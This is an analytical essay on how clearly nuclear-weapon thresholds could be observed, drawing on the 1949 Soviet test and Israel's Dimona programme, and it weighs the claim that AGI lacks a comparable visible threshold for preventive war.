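# How Clear Nuclear Thresholds Were in Practice, and What That Means for the Comparison with AI

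## The claimed contrast between nuclear and AI thresholds

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from gaining a future capability. It differs from a pre-emptive attack, which answers a strike that the attacker believes is about to come. Since 1945 the best-known debates about preventive attack have been about whether to destroy a rival's reactors and laboratories before it has a nuclear bomb. In the past few years analysts have begun to discuss preventive attacks over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. A government that expects a rival's AI to leave it defenceless might prefer to fight now.

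*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes this worry as a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, whether by covertly degrading a model's training or by physically damaging the infrastructure behind it. The paper is about superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, but the same reasoning applies to AGI if its arrival would shift power enough.

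One reply is that AI gives a would-be attacker no moment at which to attack. The bomb did, on this view, because states that build one test it and a test is hard to miss. In steps:

1. A nuclear test is a visible event, after which other governments know that the state has the bomb.
2. No comparable event will mark the arrival of AGI.
3. Without such an event, a rival has no clear moment to strike.
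4. Preventive war over AGI is therefore less likely.

Different writers make different parts of the argument, for different purposes, and they do not all mean the same thing when they say that AI lacks a threshold.

### Who makes the argument

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the boldest claim about visibility in *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil after OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025. They call nuclear weapons an "anti-analogy" for AGI. The scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, could be certain whether they had reached their goal, because an explosion "epitomizes observability". The bomb also immediately affected the war and world politics. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI's arrival to be neither obvious nor immediately consequential.

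They argue that, because of how AGI is defined, people will be able to say only in retrospect that it has arrived. Some definitions concern effects in the world, such as OpenAI's 2018 definition, which requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. That definition describes the economy as much as it describes an AI system, and nobody can check it until AI has spread through the economy. Other definitions concern inner workings that researchers find very hard to observe, such as whether a system really understands cause and effect. The most common kind relies on test scores, but developers can build systems that do well on the tests without being much use outside them. As an illustration, they cite the reception of o3, which some prominent commentators were ready to call AGI while others saw marginal improvement at best.

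An essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point calls the contrast "threshold observability" and states it more carefully. It argues that Washington could detect the first Soviet nuclear test much more easily than either side will detect the first superintelligence, but concedes that some senior American officials doubted the Soviet bomb even then. The author also expects recognition of superintelligence to come late and in stages. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in AI Snake Oil that there is no threshold to see, whereas the West Point essay holds that there may well be one, but that rivals won't have good enough intelligence on each other to tell when somebody has crossed it.

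Mazarr extends the argument to war in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay against MAIM written for a project of the RAND research institute. He says neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also says intelligence about the other side's progress would not be reliable enough to justify a war, partly because there is "no obvious threshold at which to launch an attack". He expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", sooner in some fields than in others, with years between many technical advances and any usable advantage. He thinks leaders who can see this will be less tempted to use force.

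Mazarr therefore argues both that a rival cannot tell when to strike and that no single moment would be worth striking at, since no single step confers supremacy. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, similarly argues that there is no discrete point at which a one-week lead turns into dominance, and that what matters is the gap between the two countries' capabilities. The nuclear record bears directly on whether a rival can tell when to strike, but only indirectly on whether any single moment would be worth striking at.

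Mazarr also grants that perceptions will matter at least as much as reality, and that a single profound threshold, if one appeared, could change his whole assessment. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) had already warned in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that under MAIM the same ambiguity could produce a hair-trigger balance.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used a framework of variables that shape the risk of preventive war to analyze three scenarios, and judged the probability of war low in absolute terms. They thought a state would be more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Because the conclusion does not depend only on the contrast with nuclear tests, preventive war over AI may still be unlikely if that contrast turns out to be weak.

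The argument also has a timing problem. A state planning a preventive attack wants to act before its rival has the bomb, but a successful test shows that the rival has already built at least one working device, and perhaps more. Even a perfectly visible test would therefore be an odd signal to attack, and the attacker would do better to watch for something earlier.

### From fissile material to an arsenal

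A state that wants nuclear weapons first needs fissile material, which is plutonium or highly enriched uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, which is of little use in a weapon. The rarer uranium-235 splits readily, and enrichment, usually in centrifuges, raises its share. Hamidi (2025) writes in *The Puzzle of Nuclear Status* that fuel for power reactors often contains 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, that uranium counts as highly enriched from 20 per cent, and that weapons need about 70 to 90 per cent. Plutonium forms in reactors, and a state can extract it from the used fuel by reprocessing. Both routes use equipment that also has civilian uses, which is one reason outsiders find it hard to judge a state's intentions at this stage.

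The state next needs a device that can bring the material together fast enough to explode. How much it needs to test that device depends heavily on the design.

The simplest nuclear bomb design, the gun type, fires one piece of highly enriched uranium down a barrel into another to form a supercritical mass, in which each round of fission sets off a larger one. *A step toward what?*, Mian's history of what nuclear testing has and has not been needed for, uses the Manhattan Project as its main example. The designers at Los Alamos regarded the uranium gun as straightforward. They completed the design by February 1945 and had the weapon ready for combat by early May, more than two months before anyone had set off a nuclear explosion. They never tested the bomb before it was detonated over Hiroshima.

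Plutonium was harder to use in a bomb than uranium because it spontaneously emits neutrons at a much higher rate. Stray neutrons can start the chain reaction while the pieces are still coming together, which blows them apart too soon. A plutonium gun would have had to fire the pieces together much faster. Los Alamos spent fifteen months on one, gave up in July 1944, and turned to implosion, in which conventional explosives squeeze the plutonium inwards from all sides. The scientists were far less sure of this design, and they tested it in New Mexico on 16 July 1945.

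Historians disagree about how sure the Americans were of the uranium bomb without the New Mexico test. Mian points to the Franck report of June 1945, in which a group of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago proposed a public demonstration of the gun-type bomb and expressed no concern that it might fail. Hymans (2010), in *When Does a State Become a “Nuclear Weapon State”?*, holds that without the test American scientists and policy makers would not have believed that they had the bomb, even though the uranium bomb had a different design. Both can be right, since engineers may trust a mechanism that a president or a general will not rely on in a war. But the Franck report is weak evidence that leaders were confident, because the Chicago group was arguing about how to use the bomb, and the bomb's designers were at Los Alamos.

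There is less dispute about the physics. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded in 2002 that any nation of modest technical competence could develop a gun-type uranium bomb by relying on laboratory measurements and firing the gun with a dummy projectile. South Africa had completed six such bombs between 1979 and 1989. The committee also judged that a newcomer could build simple implosion weapons, of plutonium or uranium, with "reasonable confidence" and no nuclear test, and lighter designs with somewhat less confidence. By contrast, the United States needed many tests to develop hydrogen bombs. Mian infers that testing sped up nuclear programmes and made weapons smaller and lighter, and that it "may not be a useful marker" of when a state goes nuclear.

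The last step is a set of weapons that the armed forces can deliver by aircraft or missile and count on to work. Hymans considers this technically much harder than testing a simple device. But a state can take the steps out of order. Pakistan began "cold tests", which use no fissile material, in the 1980s. According to Mian, its air force had satisfied itself by 1995 that an F-16 could drop the bomb, three years before Pakistan's first nuclear explosion. Hymans agrees that Pakistan probably fielded weapons before that explosion, but thinks any operational capability it had in those years was very limited.

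### Has it tested, or has it the material?

Two answers have dominated debate over which of these steps is the nuclear threshold, the point at which a state becomes nuclear-armed. Hymans compared them as indicators by asking which one leads to fewer wrong classifications.

The traditional sign that a state has become a nuclear power is its first test. Article IX of the Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that has "manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device" before 1 January 1967. Strategists of the 1960s also expected new nuclear powers to test. A weapon can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, so they assumed that every new nuclear power would reveal its weapon, and a test was the natural way to do so. The first five nuclear powers all behaved as the strategists expected.

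The rival indicator is a significant quantity of fissile material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, defines this as the approximate amount "for which the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The amount is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's “Significant Quantity”*, corrects two common misreadings: the figure is neither the minimum for a bomb nor a critical mass. It also includes an allowance for material lost in processing. The IAEA uses it to work out how often inspectors must visit a site to prevent anyone from diverting that much between visits. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kilograms of plutonium. If the IAEA adopted that number, its inspectors would have to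 visit about twice as often. Any proposal to change the figure is politically charged because the extra visits would cost a chronically underfunded agency a great deal.

An inspection quota is a strange boundary for the nuclear club, and according to Hymans, nobody ever decided to use it as one. Policy makers gradually came to do so while dealing with particular crises. Mohamed ElBaradei, as head of the IAEA, routinely called states with a significant quantity "virtual" nuclear weapon states. In a single book, the analyst Joseph Cirincione counted states that had tested a weapon when he celebrated the treaty's success, but states that had the material when he questioned its future.

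The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter and two co-authors made the case for the earlier marker in 1979. Inspection is supposed to give timely warning, meaning that other governments have enough time to react between discovering that a state is making a bomb and the moment it can use one. If a state already holds the material and needs only days or hours to assemble weapons, no useful time remains, and "in effect it has them". Such a state could also threaten its neighbours about as effectively as a declared nuclear power. Wohlstetter's successors go further and want governments to read the Non-Proliferation Treaty as forbidding other states to have a significant quantity of the material, or even the plants that could quickly produce it.

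Wohlstetter's marker is more useful to anyone considering a preventive attack, because it comes while prevention is still possible. Hymans nevertheless thinks it is a bad marker.

A stock of material is much harder to see than an explosion. Estimating its size takes a good deal of guesswork even when satellites can watch the known facilities, and far more when analysts suspect hidden ones. Guesswork lets politics influence the estimate, whereas "several kilotons of instantaneously released energy" are hard to dispute (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT). Turning material into a weapon also takes longer than Wohlstetter's followers assume, because programmes run into engineering and organisational trouble. Hymans's chief example is North Korea, which American intelligence credited with one or two bombs years before its very weak first test. A lower threshold might also tempt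 more states to cross it. If the world already counts a country with enough plutonium as nuclear, its leaders no longer face the grave decision that has held many leaders back.

The lower threshold would apply widely. Hamidi cites the IAEA's annual report for 2022, which counted 156 significant quantities of highly enriched uranium, or at least 3.9 tonnes, under inspection in states without nuclear weapons. This kind of uranium also has uses unrelated to bombs, such as producing medical isotopes.

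Hymans treats the test as an imperfect marker. A state that has tested a device may still need a year or more to field an arsenal. A test with a small yield can mislead, because there is no agreed minimum for success and yields below about 6 kilotons have tended to raise technical doubts. The marker also misses states that arm without testing, such as Israel. Hymans therefore keeps the test as the basic indicator, but drops it where there is incontrovertible evidence that a state has armed without one, and attaches "an asterisk" to certain untested programmes to mark lower confidence.

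Hymans gives the asterisk to military-run programmes that have a significant quantity. He reasons that a state that skips the test keeps the option of surprise, which suits an offensive strategy, and that military organisations favour offensive strategies more than civilian ones do. Of the ten states that he counts as having crossed the line, every one with a civilian-run programme tested first, as did at least three of the six with military-run programmes. That pattern fits the hypothesis, but six programmes are very few, and Hymans calls the result tentative and says that closer study might change some of the classifications. The more durable part of his proposal is to attach a level of confidence to any statement that a state is or is not nuclear.

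Hymans's defence of the test also supports the argument about AGI less than it seems to. He shows that a test is a better indicator than a stock of material, but the argument about AGI needs the stronger claim that tests let governments know where they stood. The best available indicator can still fail in the cases that matter most. The clarity of the threshold also depends partly on the instruments used to detect the explosion. In a footnote, Hymans says that establishing whether a test has taken place is "actually very difficult" and depends on first-rate long-distance monitoring, though he considers that science a success and thinks that no state could now test in secret.

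Hamidi objects to both indicators on different grounds. She distinguishes nuclear capability, what a state materially has, from nuclear status, whether others recognise it as nuclear. Technical markers cannot settle status, because governments contest it. In 2006 and again in 2010, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad declared Iran a "nuclear state" because it had enriched uranium, though it had no weapon and had conducted no test. He demanded that the world treat it as one, and other governments declined. The treaty creates a similar gap in law. Because of its 1967 cut-off, no explosion since then can make a country a nuclear-weapon state under Article IX, so India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested without acquiring the legal title. Alarm also depends on more than hardware. Hamidi quotes the political scientist Alexander Wendt's remark that the United States finds 500 British nuclear weapons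 less threatening than five North Korean ones.

Hamidi sometimes writes as though recognition mattered most. For a preventive attack it does not, because a bomb that nobody recognises can still destroy a city. But her distinction explains how governments with the same evidence can disagree about which states are nuclear.

### Five questions for each case

The claim that a test is "visible" combines several distinct claims. Each historical case can be analyzed with the same five questions.

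| Question | What a yes means | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Was the advance foreseen? | Other governments expected the state to get this far at about this time | Whether they would notice when it did |
| Was the event detected? | Instruments or informants picked up a test, or another decisive step, close to when it happened | Whose it was, and sometimes what it was |
| Was it attributed? | Governments could establish which state was responsible | Whether that state had a weapon or only an experiment |
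| Was the state's weapon status established? | Sound evidence showed whether it had usable nuclear weapons | Whether other governments would accept the finding |
| Did governments agree on it? | Those most concerned gave the same answer about the state's status | Whether the answer was correct |

A nuclear threshold can be clear in one respect and unclear in another. A government may correctly predict that a rival will build a bomb but be wrong about the date by years, which makes the forecast little help in deciding when to act. Sensors may detect an explosion over open sea without showing which state caused it. An underground explosion at a country's own test site is easy to attribute, but a low yield can leave experts unsure whether the device worked. A state can also build an arsenal without a test that sensors could detect, so others learn of it through spies, leaks and inference, if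 at all.

Agreement about a state's capability has to be considered separately from proof, because either can exist without the other. Governments can all believe that a state has a capability it lacks, or all miss one it has. They can also know the truth privately and find it convenient to say nothing, which leaves allies, rivals and the public with different beliefs about what the state can do.

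The argument about AGI assumes that governments can quickly detect a nuclear test, attribute it, infer the state's weapon status from it and agree on that inference. Quick detection alone would support only the weaker claim that nuclear explosions are easy to notice. The argument does not mention foresight, but a government that wants to prevent a bomb has to rely on it, because the other four steps may be possible only once the bomb exists.

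## The Soviet test of 1949, detected by air sampling

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb at 7 a.m. on 29 August 1949, at Semipalatinsk in north-eastern Kazakhstan. Lavrenti Beria, the secret-police chief, ran the Soviet programme. Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb* recounts that he telephoned an observer who had attended American tests in 1946 to ask whether the explosion looked like the American one, and was told that it did. Beria then rang Stalin, who had his own man at the site and already knew.

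Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the episode, writes that Soviet leaders wanted to keep the test secret so that the United States would have no incentive to speed up its own weapons work. They didn't know that the United States could detect a test. Stalin's government evidently thought it had more to fear from an alarmed United States than to gain from a deterrent that barely existed, which is not what the strategists of the 1960s would expect of a new nuclear power. If the United States had not searched for debris, its first rival to cross the nuclear threshold might have done so unnoticed.

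### A detection network only months old

In April 1947 Lewis Strauss, a former banker who had just joined the US Atomic Energy Commission, asked what the government was doing to detect foreign atomic tests at long range, and learned that it was doing nothing. Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, veterans of the Naval Research Laboratory, which soon took up the problem, tell this story in *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* (1996). That September General Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, gave overall responsibility for detection to the air force, which set up a secret office called AFOAT-1 to do the work. American bomb tests in the Pacific in the spring of 1948 served as a rehearsal. According to Burr, an "Interim Surveillance Research Net" was operating routinely by the spring of 1949, a few months before the Soviet test. A fuller system, combining chemical analysis of debris with seismic and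 acoustic detection, did not yet exist.

The network also nearly lost its funding. Northrup and Rock (1966), in *The Detection of Joe 1*, describe a long fight between AFOAT-1, where Northrup was technical director, and the defence department's research board, which thought the money better spent elsewhere. AFOAT-1 had asked for $30 million, but budget cuts reduced this first to $12 million and then to $6 million. By 16 September 1949, when Soviet debris was already in the laboratories, the board had approved another cut and ordered a stop to further spending. Its chairman reversed the order because of what the network had collected.

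The method was simple. A nuclear explosion in the open air throws radioactive particles high into the atmosphere, and prevailing winds carry particles from the Soviet Union east over the Pacific. Weather planes on regular routes between Japan, Alaska and the North Pole carried paper filters that trapped particles from the air. The crews changed the filters every few hours without knowing what they were for. After each flight, technicians measured each filter with a Geiger counter, and any reading above a set threshold triggered an alert.

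AFOAT-1 treated every alert as a possible bomb until its staff found an innocent explanation. By September 1949 they had explained 111 alerts, and Burr notes that all had natural causes, such as earthquakes.

### Alert 112

On 3 September a plane flew from Misawa in Japan to Eielson air base in Alaska. One of its filters, exposed for three hours at 18,000 feet, gave 85 counts per minute. The alarm threshold was 50, which AFOAT-1 had lowered from 100 only on 1 August. That filter would not have raised an alarm under the old threshold, but a second filter from the same plane, which gave 153 counts per minute, would have.

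The first reading was marginal, and the duty staff in Washington had good reason to expect a 112th false alarm. A chart from that Friday's intelligence briefing gave 1953 as the most likely year for a Soviet test. The staff remeasured the filters every few hours, and the rate at which the radioactivity faded pointed increasingly to fresh fission products, the fragments left when heavy atoms split. AFOAT-1 then sent out as many planes as it could, and with their samples the evidence was no longer marginal. Between 3 and 16 September, 92 special flights collected more than 500 radioactive samples from an area stretching from Guam to the North Pole and from California to the British Isles. Of these, 167 gave over 1,000 counts per minute.

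Even so, confirmation took more than two weeks. On 9 September the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told President Truman about "an abnormal radio-active contamination" over the North Pacific. *How the U.S. Found Out About Russia's First Nuclear Test* (Lynch, 2019) lists Hillenkoetter's possible explanations. The first was an atomic explosion in Asia. The others were a volcano that had erupted in northern Japan a week earlier, gas from the American plutonium works at Hanford, and waste or an accident at a Soviet bomb plant. Hillenkoetter added that nothing yet confirmed a man-made explosion.

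Several groups then tested the explosion hypothesis separately. The United States warned Britain that the radioactive air would pass north of Scotland, and British planes found debris in it. Britain's own next scheduled sampling flight was not due until 14 September, and Burr thinks it might have missed important evidence. Tracerlab, the private company that analysed samples for AFOAT-1, did most of the chemistry. AFOAT-1 also sent a sample to the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. In a report of 4 October, after the public announcement, the laboratory confirmed that the radioactivity came mainly from fission products that were probably no more than a month old.

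The Navy collected the richest samples from rainwater. Its scientists had noticed in 1948 that their detectors registered more radioactivity in wet weather. They put up corrugated aluminium roofs of a thousand square feet each in Washington and at Kodiak in Alaska, and ran the rainwater into tanks. They then added aluminium sulphate, which clumps together and drags fine particles to the bottom, leaving a sludge that chemists could analyse. Friedman and his co-authors had asked for $80,000 to build a network of such stations. They recall that the Air Force objected that the method depended on rain falling in the right place. In September 1949 rain fell at Kodiak, and the samples yielded tens of thousands of counts per minute.

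A panel chaired by Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, reviewed the results. Its members included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos. On 20 September the panel reported that it believed an atomic bomb had exploded, and Truman told the public three days later.

### Reading the debris

The debris also showed what the bomb was made of. Plutonium and uranium-235 break into fragments in somewhat different proportions, so the mix of fission products can show which one was the fuel. The samples also contained neptunium-239, which forms when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, so the chemists concluded that the device contained a good deal of ordinary uranium as well. By 19 September AFOAT-1 had identified it as a plutonium bomb with a uranium tamper, a heavy shell that holds the core together for a moment longer as it explodes. The Bush panel thought the bomb's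 composition was similar to that of the first American bomb, exploded in New Mexico in 1945.

The Kodiak rainwater provided more direct proof. Navy chemists separated a tiny amount of plutonium from it, and a colleague checked the identification by measuring the tracks its alpha particles left in photographic emulsion. A chemist at the University of California later found that the plutonium's isotopic composition pointed to an explosion rather than a reactor accident. This ruled out the most troublesome rival explanation, since an accident at a Soviet plant could also have put plutonium and fission products into the air.

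Fission products can also date an explosion, because each isotope decays at its own fixed rate. Let N₁ and N₂ be the amounts of two isotopes in the debris, and λ₁ and λ₂ their decay constants, each equal to ln 2 (about 0.693) divided by the isotope's half-life. Both amounts fall exponentially, so their ratio R = N₁/N₂ falls from its starting value R₀ as

R = R₀ e^(−(λ₁ − λ₂)t)

Solving for the time since the explosion gives

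t = ln(R₀/R) / (λ₁ − λ₂)

Chemists know R₀ from the proportions in which fission produces the two isotopes. They use a ratio because they cannot know what share of the bomb's debris reached the filter, and that share cancels out as long as both isotopes travelled together.

Barium-140, for example, has a half-life of about 12.75 days, and zirconium-95 has one of about 64 days. Their decay constants are therefore about 0.0544 and 0.0108 per day, a difference of 0.0436. If the ratio of barium to zirconium has fallen by half since the explosion, the debris is about 16 days old (0.693/0.0436). Debris with that ratio on 14 September would date from 29 August. An error of 10 per cent in the ratio changes the date by about two days, so a careful analyst would give a range of dates and compare several pairs of isotopes.

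The American estimates were ranges. The Navy estimated that the fission probably occurred no earlier than 24 August. AFOAT-1's range was 27 to 30 August, and General Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, gave 26 to 29 August in his report to the defence secretary. All three ranges include the true date.

The location was much harder to determine. Meteorologists traced the air masses backwards, but the Bush panel could place the explosion only somewhere over Asia between the 35th and 170th meridians east, from just west of Moscow to beyond Kamchatka. Debris does not reveal who made a bomb, but the Americans could attribute this one with confidence because the Soviet Union was the only plausible candidate in that area. Seismic and acoustic records had shown nothing at first. Analysts later rechecked the acoustic records and found weak signals at two stations, which gave them the site, the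 time and a yield of about 20 kilotons.

### The forecast

On 20 September, the day the Bush panel reported that a bomb had exploded, CIA analysts issued a paper giving mid-1953 as the "most probable date" for the first Soviet bomb. Burr attributes the mistake to the analysts being cut off from scientific intelligence.

The CIA's forecasts of the first Soviet bomb had become less accurate over three years. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces them through the papers of the agency's Office of Reports and Estimates. In October 1946 the office expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947 it doubted that one could appear before 1953. Hillenkoetter's memorandum to Truman, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), gave mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date and mid-1953 as the most probable. Steury thinks this projection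 last appeared on 24 August 1949, but Burr cites the paper of 20 September by number and title, so the later date looks right.

The error came mainly from underestimating the Soviet uranium supply. Western analysts believed from pre-war geological surveys that the Soviet Union had little good ore, and the United States and Britain had bought up most of the richest supplies elsewhere. In early 1947, however, a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of distilled calcium a month, when the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no plausible use on such a scale except in making uranium metal, and the quantity implied up to 60 tons of uranium a month. In a June 1947 report, analysts acknowledged that the calcium seemed to point to two plutonium reactors, but dismissed the idea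 because the estimated ore reserves could not support a project of that size.

They also assumed that the Soviet programme would advance at about the pace of the American one. But Soviet scientists knew from the start that a bomb could work, and Burr estimates that espionage saved them a year or two. By the summer of 1949 the Americans had better evidence but focused on the wrong type of reactor. The State Department's comments on that July's estimate say there was definite proof of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water, which slows neutrons in some reactors, but not even "low grade rumors" of graphite pure enough to do the same job. If the Soviets relied on heavy water alone, they could not have enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* explains that they had chosen a graphite reactor instead.

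In October Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee that the estimate had been off by only "a few months", counting from its earliest date, mid-1950. Senator Eugene Millikin called it a "very bad mis-estimate". Millikin was closer to the truth, because a planner uses the most probable date, which was nearly four years late. A government that relied on that date would have thought it had until 1953 to decide whether to attack. Hillenkoetter had a point about the earliest date, which was about ten months late, and a government that took it seriously would have been preparing for a Soviet bomb in 1950.

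### What the announcement left unclear

Truman's brief, cautious announcement, *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test* (1949), said there was evidence that "an atomic explosion occurred in the U.S.S.R." Truman did not call it a bomb or a test, gave no date more exact than "within recent weeks", and did not explain how the government knew. Officials kept the evidence secret for years, so the public and most foreign governments had to take the American account largely on trust.

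The timing of the announcement was a political choice. Elsey's notes on *Statement by the President* (1949), based on interviews with Truman, record that it was delayed because Truman wanted to be sure and because Britain was about to devalue the pound, which would have meant two shocks at once. Savage (1949), an official at the State Department, recorded that on 21 September Secretary of State Dean Acheson and the British foreign minister, Ernest Bevin, were still advising against an announcement. Northrup and Rock recall that on the 23rd officials were discussing a further delay when they were warned by telephone that rumours of the test were about to become public. Washington might well have kept the secret longer, in which case two governments hostile to each other would have known about the bomb while the rest of the world did not.

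The Soviet government had hoped to keep its bomb secret, and its reply confused matters further. The official news agency, TASS, neither confirmed nor denied a test. It suggested that foreigners might have noticed large-scale blasting for canals, mines and hydroelectric stations, and said that the Soviet Union had possessed the secret of the atomic weapon since 1947. The New Zealand Press Association's *Grave Doubts Held* (1949) compared the two versions of the statement and found that the English text more strongly implied that the Soviet Union had the bomb itself, not only the secret.

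Officials in Washington rejected the claim, saying that American instruments would have picked up any earlier explosion. They could not be sure of that, because the United States had no working network in November 1947. They were right that the claim was false, but their better evidence came from Kodiak, where a Navy chemist tested pond water for old fallout in July 1948 and found none. His colleagues took this as a sign that no Soviet bomb had exploded in the air for several years.

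Nobody could tell from one explosion how many usable bombs the Soviet Union had. American intelligence had underestimated Soviet capabilities before the test, but within weeks it was overestimating them. In early October Air Force intelligence judged that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic weapons to the north-western United States and return home, and could reach targets further east on one-way missions. According to Burr, the Soviet Union actually had only a handful of deliverable weapons by the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953.

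The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949), revised on 25 October, dated the explosion only to around the first of September and described the bomb as "probably" made of plutonium. By the following April, the CIA's *Estimate of the Effects of the Soviet Possession of the Atomic Bomb* tentatively projected 100 Soviet bombs during 1953 and 200 between mid-1954 and the end of 1955. In 1948 Hillenkoetter had told Truman to expect at most 50 by 1955. The intelligence branches of the State Department, Army, Navy and Air Force all dissented from the new paper, for differing reasons. The agencies agreed that the bomb existed but disagreed about what the Soviet Union would do with it.

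Truman himself was among the doubters. Shortly after he left office in January 1953, he told a reporter, "I am not convinced they have the bomb," and questioned whether the Soviets had the know-how to make the complicated mechanism work. Time's *EX-PRESIDENTS* reported the remark and pointed out that it contradicted Truman's own announcements of three Soviet explosions. The Joint Congressional Committee on Atomic Energy replied that a board of leading physicists had been unanimous and that no intelligence evidence had ever been so clear-cut.

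The scientific case was very strong despite Truman's doubts. His doubts show that a leader could see the best evidence available, act on it in public for years and still not quite believe it. His disbelief may have come more from his view of Russians than from the chemistry. An essay in War on the Rocks reports that he had earlier predicted they would "never" match the American achievement.

### A military build-up instead of preventive war

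On the day of the announcement, Acheson told reporters that the explosion made no change in American policy. But in April 1950 an interagency report to the National Security Council, known as NSC 68, called for a huge increase in military spending to offset the effects of Stalin's bomb. Burr counts the test as only one of several things that prompted the report. Soviet leaders had kept quiet about the test in the hope of avoiding such a build-up. Burr also thinks the bomb emboldened Stalin, who soon approved North Korea's plan to invade the South.

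NSC 68, written by officials from the State and Defense Departments, also considered war against the Soviet Union and rejected it. It judged that an American atomic attack would not by itself force Moscow to surrender, that Soviet forces would still be able to dominate most of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack morally repugnant. These objections applied even though the United States had a clear signal that the Soviet Union had crossed the nuclear threshold, the kind of signal that AGI is supposed to lack.

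The United States detected the test early enough for an attack to have some military point. The Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons by the end of 1951, so for roughly two years after the test an attack would have met little nuclear retaliation. But American leaders could not see this clearly, because their own Air Force was telling them that Soviet bombers could already reach American targets.

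The answers to the five questions are mixed:

| Question | The Soviet Union in 1949 |
|---|---|
| Was the advance foreseen? | In general, yes. The most probable date was nearly four years too late. |
| Was the event detected? | Yes, five days after the test, with confirmation about two and a half weeks later. |
| Was it attributed? | Yes, from wind patterns and the lack of any other plausible candidate. |
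| Was the state's weapon status established? | In part. The debris proved a working plutonium device but gave no count of usable bombs. |
| Did governments agree on it? | Largely. The American, British and Canadian governments announced the explosion together, while Moscow claimed a bomb since 1947. |

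## Israel's arsenal, never declared and never openly tested

Most experts believe that Israel has a large and technically sophisticated nuclear arsenal, but its government does not officially admit to having one, and it has apparently never tested a bomb. In 1949 American scientists could date the first Soviet explosion to within a few days. With no known test to go by, scholars put Israel's crossing of the nuclear threshold anywhere between 1966 and 1973. Avner Cohen, who wrote *Israel and the Bomb* (1998), has pieced together much of the history from declassified American records and interviews, often working with William Burr.

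### The reactor at Dimona

In 1955 Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion ordered a secret study of how Israel could equip itself to make nuclear explosives. He gave the job to Shimon Peres, the director general of the Ministry of Defense, who thought Israel should buy as much as possible from abroad. According to *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015), France agreed in 1957 to help build a large reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert, and Norway agreed in 1959 to sell Israel heavy water. Israel had also asked the United States for a reactor, but because that reactor could make plutonium, Washington insisted on strict safeguards, and Israel dropped the request. It bought only a small research reactor from an American company, and Cohen and Burr think this reactor was useful mainly as camouflage for the one at Dimona.

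American diplomats first heard of Dimona in the summer of 1960, at least two years after digging began. An American businessman told them he had learned from an Israeli oil executive about a power reactor under construction. That September, the American ambassador, Ogden Reid, was touring the Negev by helicopter when someone in his party asked about a large building site. Their host, Treasury official Addy Cohen, said it was a textile plant. More than fifty years later, he told the historians that he had made this up on the spot, and that there really was a textile plant near Dimona.

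The story lasted about three months. Henry Gomberg, a professor of nuclear engineering from Michigan, visited Israel in the autumn and learned that the secret project involved experiments with plutonium. Photographs from the period plainly show a reactor dome. On 8 December the American intelligence agencies concluded in a special estimate that "plutonium production for weapons is at least one major purpose of this effort". They expected the first weapons-grade plutonium in 1963 or 1964, possibly as early as 1962. Ben-Gurion maintained that the reactor was entirely peaceful. Eisenhower's officials did not believe him, but they had only weeks left in office, and they only asked questions and urged Israel to admit foreign scientists.

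Cohen and Burr call the late discovery of Dimona an intelligence failure at least as serious as the later failures over India. The agencies correctly identified a weapons project several years before it produced a weapon, but Cohen and Burr argue that if the Americans had found Dimona a year or two earlier, pressure on France and Norway might have ended the project. The National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed* goes further, suggesting that the late 1950s may have been the only time when the United States could have persuaded Israel not to build the bomb, in exchange for a security guarantee. Nobody can prove this, but if it is right, the best time for prevention came when there was little to see at the site except an excavation.

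### What the American visitors missed

President Kennedy pressed Israel to accept regular inspections of Dimona, as Cohen and Burr describe in *Kennedy, Dimona and the Nuclear Proliferation Problem*. American scientists visited the site through most of the 1960s.

The visitors most needed to look for a reprocessing plant, because Israel could not use the reactor's plutonium in a bomb without one. An American intelligence report had correctly stated in 1960 that Dimona would include such a plant. But the plant was underground, and the visitors never found it despite years of access to the site. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, every known American intelligence report after that one treated whether the plant existed as unsettled until the late 1960s.

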